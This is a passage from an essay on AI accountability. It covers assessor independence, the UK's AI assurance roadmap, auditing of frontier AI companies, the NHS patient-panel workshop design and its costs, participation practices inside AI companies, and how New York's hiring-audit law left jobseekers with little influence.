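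Alternatively, someone other than the developer can choose the assessor. *Going pro?* mentions that in some fields a government may appoint one. The NHS committee would have had similar independence, since applicants could not choose its members and the NHS would have funded it. An assessor chosen this way does not need to please the developer, though it may feel pressure to satisfy whoever appointed it.

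### Plans for a British profession and for auditing frontier companies

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (September 2025) favours professionalisation. Britain had an estimated 524 companies in the AI assurance market, and the government wanted to help the market grow while making its quality clearer. Some certificates in AI assurance existed, but no organisation accredited by UKAS issued them.

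The government considered three ways of improving quality: certifying or registering individual professionals, certifying the processes that assessors use, and accrediting whole firms. It chose the first as the most promising in the near term. Certifying a process can be slow and expensive, and might imply agreement on methods where there is none. The government also thought the market was too young for firms to be accredited. Immediately creating a professional standard with a regulated industry body might also be premature, so the plan started with preparatory work.

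A consortium of professional bodies and quality assurance organisations was to do this work. In its first year it would write a voluntary code of ethics, help develop a skills framework, and find out what information different kinds of assessor need. A certification or registration scheme could follow, perhaps starting with auditors because auditing is relatively mature. The government also set aside £11 million for new assurance methods, and applications for the first round were due to open in spring 2026.

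The plan covers competence more fully than independence. It describes "third-party" firms that both verify AI systems and sell tailored services to companies that lack the expertise. An assessor hired this way is a second party under the definitions in *Going pro?*. A code of ethics could set out how assessors should handle conflicts of interest, but a voluntary code does not bind firms that don't sign it.

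The UK government is similarly cautious about data in its plan. It acknowledges that companies may withhold information for commercial confidentiality or because they do not realise how risky their systems are. The consortium's research would inform guidelines on what to share, and the government would later look for ways to put them into practice. Groves's 2024 proposal would have made sharing a legal duty from the start.

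*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is about third-party assessment of safety and security practices at the companies that build the most advanced AI. An auditor would therefore have to look at how a company works, not only at the outputs of one product.

The authors come from 27 organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, which test advanced models for dangerous capabilities and behaviour, and UL Solutions, a safety testing and certification company. Such organisations know assessment work well, but they may also gain from greater demand for it. The same was largely true of the interviewees who told Groves and colleagues that their own organisation should set the standards.

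Access to information could be even harder to get at these companies than in New York. One interviewee for *Going pro?* who evaluates AI models worried about national security and catastrophic risks while a model is still in internal development. Outsiders cannot test a model that a company has not released. When a vendor refused to cooperate in New York, the employer sometimes had its own records, but an auditor examining an unreleased model would have to rely on its developer for nearly all the evidence.

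## What affected people add, and what keeps them out

An assessor can be independent of a developer and still know little about what it is like to be affected by a system. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's NHS report, Groves and her co-authors argue that affected people can name harms that developers miss, and can belong to the forum that judges the developers. For example, a team building software to read chest scans will probably think about missed tumours, while a patient who lives two hours from the hospital might ask about people who have to return for a second scan because of a false alarm.

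The workshop in the NHS design was meant to let patients contribute this kind of knowledge and also take part in judging the developers.

### The NHS workshop

In an early version of the design, each applicant would have run its own public consultation. British health research already has a tradition of "patient and public involvement", which many funders require, but its quality varies. Some companies also had trouble finding anyone to involve. "Why would they want to talk to us?" asked one interviewee from a small company. Because of the interviews, the final version gives the job of consulting the public to the NHS AI Lab.

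The Lab would recruit a paid panel of 25 to 30 patients and members of the public. The panel would reflect the range of people the software might affect, including differences in ethnic background, health condition and access to care, but would not be a statistical sample of the country. It could include, for example, someone from a local group that supports immigrants. A two-hour induction would explain what an algorithm is, what an impact assessment is for and how different patients might fare under an example system.

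Between 8 and 12 panellists would then attend a three-hour workshop on each application. The developers would have 20 minutes to explain in plain English what their system does, who will use it and what effects they have already considered. After 20 minutes of questions, the panellists would spend up to an hour discussing who might benefit, who might suffer if the system failed, and what could reduce the harm. The developers would watch this discussion and speak only if the facilitator needed a technical or factual point cleared up. The panellists would then group the harms into themes and vote on which mattered most. The developers could put questions to the panellists only after this vote.

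Independent experts, whom the report calls "critical friends", would help the panellists explore the issues. One would know about technology and society, and another might be a clinician. The NHS rapporteur would write up the meeting, and the panellists would check the account. The developers would then send the panel their plans for reducing harm, and the panel would have two to four weeks to comment.

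Under its guidelines, the Data Access Committee should check whether the developers left anything in the rapporteur's account unaddressed and whether the Lab recruited the panel properly.

Annex 3 of the report estimates the cost of a 30-person panel for a batch of five applications. Recruitment would cost £3,000, at £100 a person, and administration £2,000 to £4,000. Each panellist would earn £20 to £30 an hour for 23 hours of work, made up of two hours for the induction, 15 for five workshops and six for reviewing five sets of plans. Pay for the whole panel would therefore be £13,800 to £20,700. The total is £18,800 to £27,700, or roughly £3,800 to £5,500 per application.

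The pay estimate is probably too high, because it is based on all 30 panellists attending every workshop. If 12 people attended each one and only they reviewed the plans, the hours would fall to 312 and the pay to between £6,240 and £9,360. But the total leaves out the panel coordinator's salary, any freelance facilitators and the cost of venues. Groves and her co-authors expect the process to cost more than a data protection impact assessment, mainly because of the workshops, and argue that this is a necessary cost of building AI for high-stakes medical care.

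### Participation washing and the limits of the design

Mona Sloane and colleagues introduced the term "participation washing" in 2020 for public participation that exploits the people who take part. An organisation might ignore their ideas, pay them too little or never explain what it wants from them. It can then present the exercise as proof of its good intentions. The NHS report warns in particular that a company running its own consultation might play down criticism.

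The design has several protections against this. Panellists are paid and get expert help, and the company does not write the official record of what they said. The most important protection is that the committee compares the two accounts, which makes it risky for a company to play down criticism.

Annex 3 allows the facilitator to be a user researcher from the applicant's own organisation and to act as rapporteur as well. An employee of the applicant could therefore write the account that is meant as a check on the applicant. Under the main text, the NHS supplies both people, which avoids this problem, and any trial would need to follow that version.

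The panel also only advises. An 11-member committee makes the decisions, and only two of its members represent patients, which Groves and her co-authors concede "may disempower the patients". If everybody attended, the two would need four allies for a majority. The draft rules require a biomedical scientist and a social scientist for a quorum, but not a patient representative. Annex 3 suggests that one or two panellists should ideally sit on the committee as full members, which would at least give someone from the workshops a part in its decisions.

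The authors say that participants would ideally help make design decisions. They would meet again before a system went into use, to say whether it should be used, and once more afterwards, to report any harms that had emerged. All this was beyond the scope of the project.

It is also unclear whether the workshops could cope with a national platform. Every application needs a workshop, and the Lab expected many applications. It suggested selecting those that most needed one, but someone would have to guess which projects were risky before the public had discussed them, and would probably focus on the kinds of harm that existing checks already catch. Groves and her co-authors recommend holding workshops for every application at first, in quarterly batches. Later, the committee could use its past decisions to sort applications, and similar projects might share a workshop.

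### Participation inside AI companies

The NHS could have insisted on a workshop because it controlled the images. *Going public* is about companies that face no such condition. Groves and colleagues wrote it up as both a conference paper and a longer discussion paper.

The researchers interviewed 12 people, all of whom worked in Europe or North America. Nine were industry practitioners, of whom four worked at start-ups, three at large companies and two at companies that develop AI research. The other three were experts from universities and a non-profit organisation. The researchers had sent 47 personal invitations, and another 12 people explicitly declined, a couple of them citing burnout.

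Most interviewees thought of participation as a way to do good, and associated it with including marginalised people, sharing power and making companies more accountable. They also saw a business case, since listening to people may help a company build products they want and improve its reputation. Some were frustrated that shareholders would accept only the business case. One practitioner at a large company worried about using what participants said as a "marketing veneer of responsible AI".

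The interviewees named 19 methods, but some were methods they had only heard of or knew from other fields, so the number is a poor guide to what companies do. Groves and colleagues sorted the methods using the "Ladder of Citizen Participation", which Sherry Arnstein devised in 1969 to rank forms of public involvement by how much power they give people. They put citizens' juries and cooperatives near the top, consultation and user testing among the "degrees of tokenism", and surveys at the bottom, under "non-participation".

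A method's name does not reliably indicate its place on Arnstein's ladder. The NHS workshop follows the method of a citizens' jury, but its panel only advises, so Arnstein might well have placed it lower.

Consultation was the most common method, but companies often consulted specialists in fields such as law, education or health rather than the public. One practitioner said that these experts sign non-disclosure agreements and that their contributions become the company's intellectual property. Companies usually consulted them late, for quick feedback on an existing product. By then it is too late to ask whether the product is a good idea, which may be the question affected people most want to discuss.

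### What gets in the way

Practitioners' incentives mostly discouraged participation. Product teams have to launch products, and consultation slows them down without any obvious return. One interviewee doubted that years of critical headlines had affected their company's share price or revenue. There was also pressure to get convenient results, and the same interviewee recalled an instruction to "go back and get a different answer" from participants.

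Participation also takes money, time and skills that many AI teams lack. Few of their members have a background in social science or have worked with community groups. Even a sympathetic practitioner might have more urgent work. One would have spent more time on public engagement, but the company's language model needed to become much more truthful.

Responsibility for participation was often unclear. An ethics or policy team might see the need for it, but researchers and engineers would have to act on the results. Practitioners who cared about participation often worked apart from those researchers and engineers, and from one another.

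Some practitioners held back from involving affected people because they were afraid of exploiting them. They knew about participation washing, and a few wondered whether no participation would be better than participation done badly. Critics' warnings about the practice may therefore discourage conscientious practitioners more than cynical ones.

The lack of shared methods made the fear worse. One practitioner asked, "What does 'responsible crowdsourcing' actually look like?" Companies had little reason to publish their experience, which they might regard as intellectual property or a risk to their reputation, so each team had to start more or less from scratch.

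General-purpose AI is harder for a panel to discuss than software that looks for lung cancer, because a model that can write essays, code and legal letters has no single use or affected group. One interviewee had brought members of the public together to discuss the benefits and harms of AI models in general, but the exercise lacked focus and the company did not find it useful. In their discussion paper, Groves and colleagues are inconsistent about how serious this obstacle is. They call for more research in the executive summary, but say in the findings chapter that participation methods are "not well-suited" to such models.

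The milder version is more convincing. A hospital that builds a product on a general-purpose model could hold a workshop like the NHS one, because by then the use is clear. But the workshop would leave out decisions that only the model's developer can make, such as what data to train it on, and the public has an interest in those too. As one interviewee pointed out, people who posted pictures online in 2007 could not have known that a company would train a model on those pictures.

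Most of the people who reported these obstacles wanted more participation, so their explanation of why executives resist it is partly second-hand. An executive might say that the company already learns what it needs to know from user testing.

### What Groves and colleagues recommend

The conference paper recommends that executives connect the people interested in participation, fund their work and let them publish what they learn. It also recommends that governments provide regulatory incentives, money and help with evaluation. Most interviewees also wanted some regulation, and two pointed to the patient involvement that the US Food and Drug Administration requires for medical devices. One warned that companies would look for ways around any rules.

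The discussion paper is more cautious and makes no firm policy recommendations. It proposes that companies test methods openly, that a broad coalition develop standards, and that researchers study how participation could fit into audits, impact assessments and regulation. It argues that industry should not lead the standards work because companies might define good participation as whatever suits them. It also suggests that governments could require a minimum level of participation in the AI systems they buy.

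Procurement is the most promising of these ideas because it would give companies a reason to act. The appeal to executives is weaker because, if the interviewees are right about commercial incentives, executives have little reason to respond to it.

### Jobseekers in New York

Local Law 144 gave affected people a role but not much help. According to *Auditing Work*, the law was based on the assumption that jobseekers would read published audits and make better-informed choices, and that employers and vendors would move towards fairer tools to protect their reputations. The paper also says that the law gave candidates a right to opt out of automated analysis and have a human decide instead.

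If an employer declares its tool exempt, jobseekers will probably get neither an audit nor a notice, and they have no formal way to challenge the decision. Without a notice, those who don't know the tool is being used will get little use from an opt-out.

Even a published audit may not help jobseekers much. Some auditors doubted that people could use one to decide whether to apply for a job or whether they would prefer a human reviewer. Another thought that a harmed jobseeker who complained to the city would face an impossible burden of proof. The audits also leave out disability, age and religion, so a disabled applicant cannot learn from one how the tool treats disabled people.

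Jobseekers had little influence on the rules either. Civil society organisations submitted 13 of the 46 comments on the final draft, but these mostly discussed algorithmic accountability in general. Labour groups were poorly represented, and only a few comments described in detail what the rules would mean for applicants. *Auditing Work* recommends that policymakers seek out the people such systems affect. Auditors will not necessarily speak for them. One interviewee did not think it was their job to satisfy applicants' needs as well as the client's.

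An NHS panellist would have had training, pay, expert help and a committee waiting for the results, while someone looking for work in New York has to find the audit, interpret a table of impact ratios and possibly hire a lawyer.

### Whether consultation changes who has power

Critics object that a company running a consultation chooses the question, the participants and what to do with the answers. *Going public*, by Groves and colleagues, largely supports them. It concludes that participation in commercial labs gave participants no decision-making power and had little lasting effect. The discussion paper warns that narrow consultations can turn into rubber-stamping, and one expert recalled meetings in which those in charge took the expert's mere presence as approval.

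The larger exercises in the discussion paper show that companies can overcome some of the obstacles to participation without giving up any control. In 2018, Google DeepMind and the Royal Society of Arts, a British charity, held a citizens' jury of 25 to 29 people on when it is appropriate to use automated decision systems. The jury met early enough to influence what the company might build, but there was no clear way for its conclusions to affect DeepMind's research.

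In 2022, Meta and Stanford University consulted several thousand people from more than 30 countries about bullying and harassment on Meta's services. Cost was evidently not a barrier, and the participants had specific policy proposals to discuss. Yet one of the project's advisers thought Meta could have given the participants more power over the decision.

OpenAI took another approach in May 2023, when it offered grants to design democratic ways of deciding how systems such as ChatGPT should behave. Paying outsiders to develop methods could help with the shortage of skills and shared practice, but a company could still ignore the public's views after using a good method to collect them.

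Company-run consultation can still reveal a harm, and the company may fix it because doing so is cheap or good for business. The objection is much stronger against treating consultation as accountability. Accountability requires at least that participants have a right to a reasoned answer and that somebody outside the company can act if the answer is poor, both of which the NHS design offered.

People can gain more power when they control something the developer needs. Māori speakers in New Zealand recorded and annotated 300 hours of their language for speech technology and wrote their own rules for how the work should continue. Individual patients and jobseekers rarely have that leverage.
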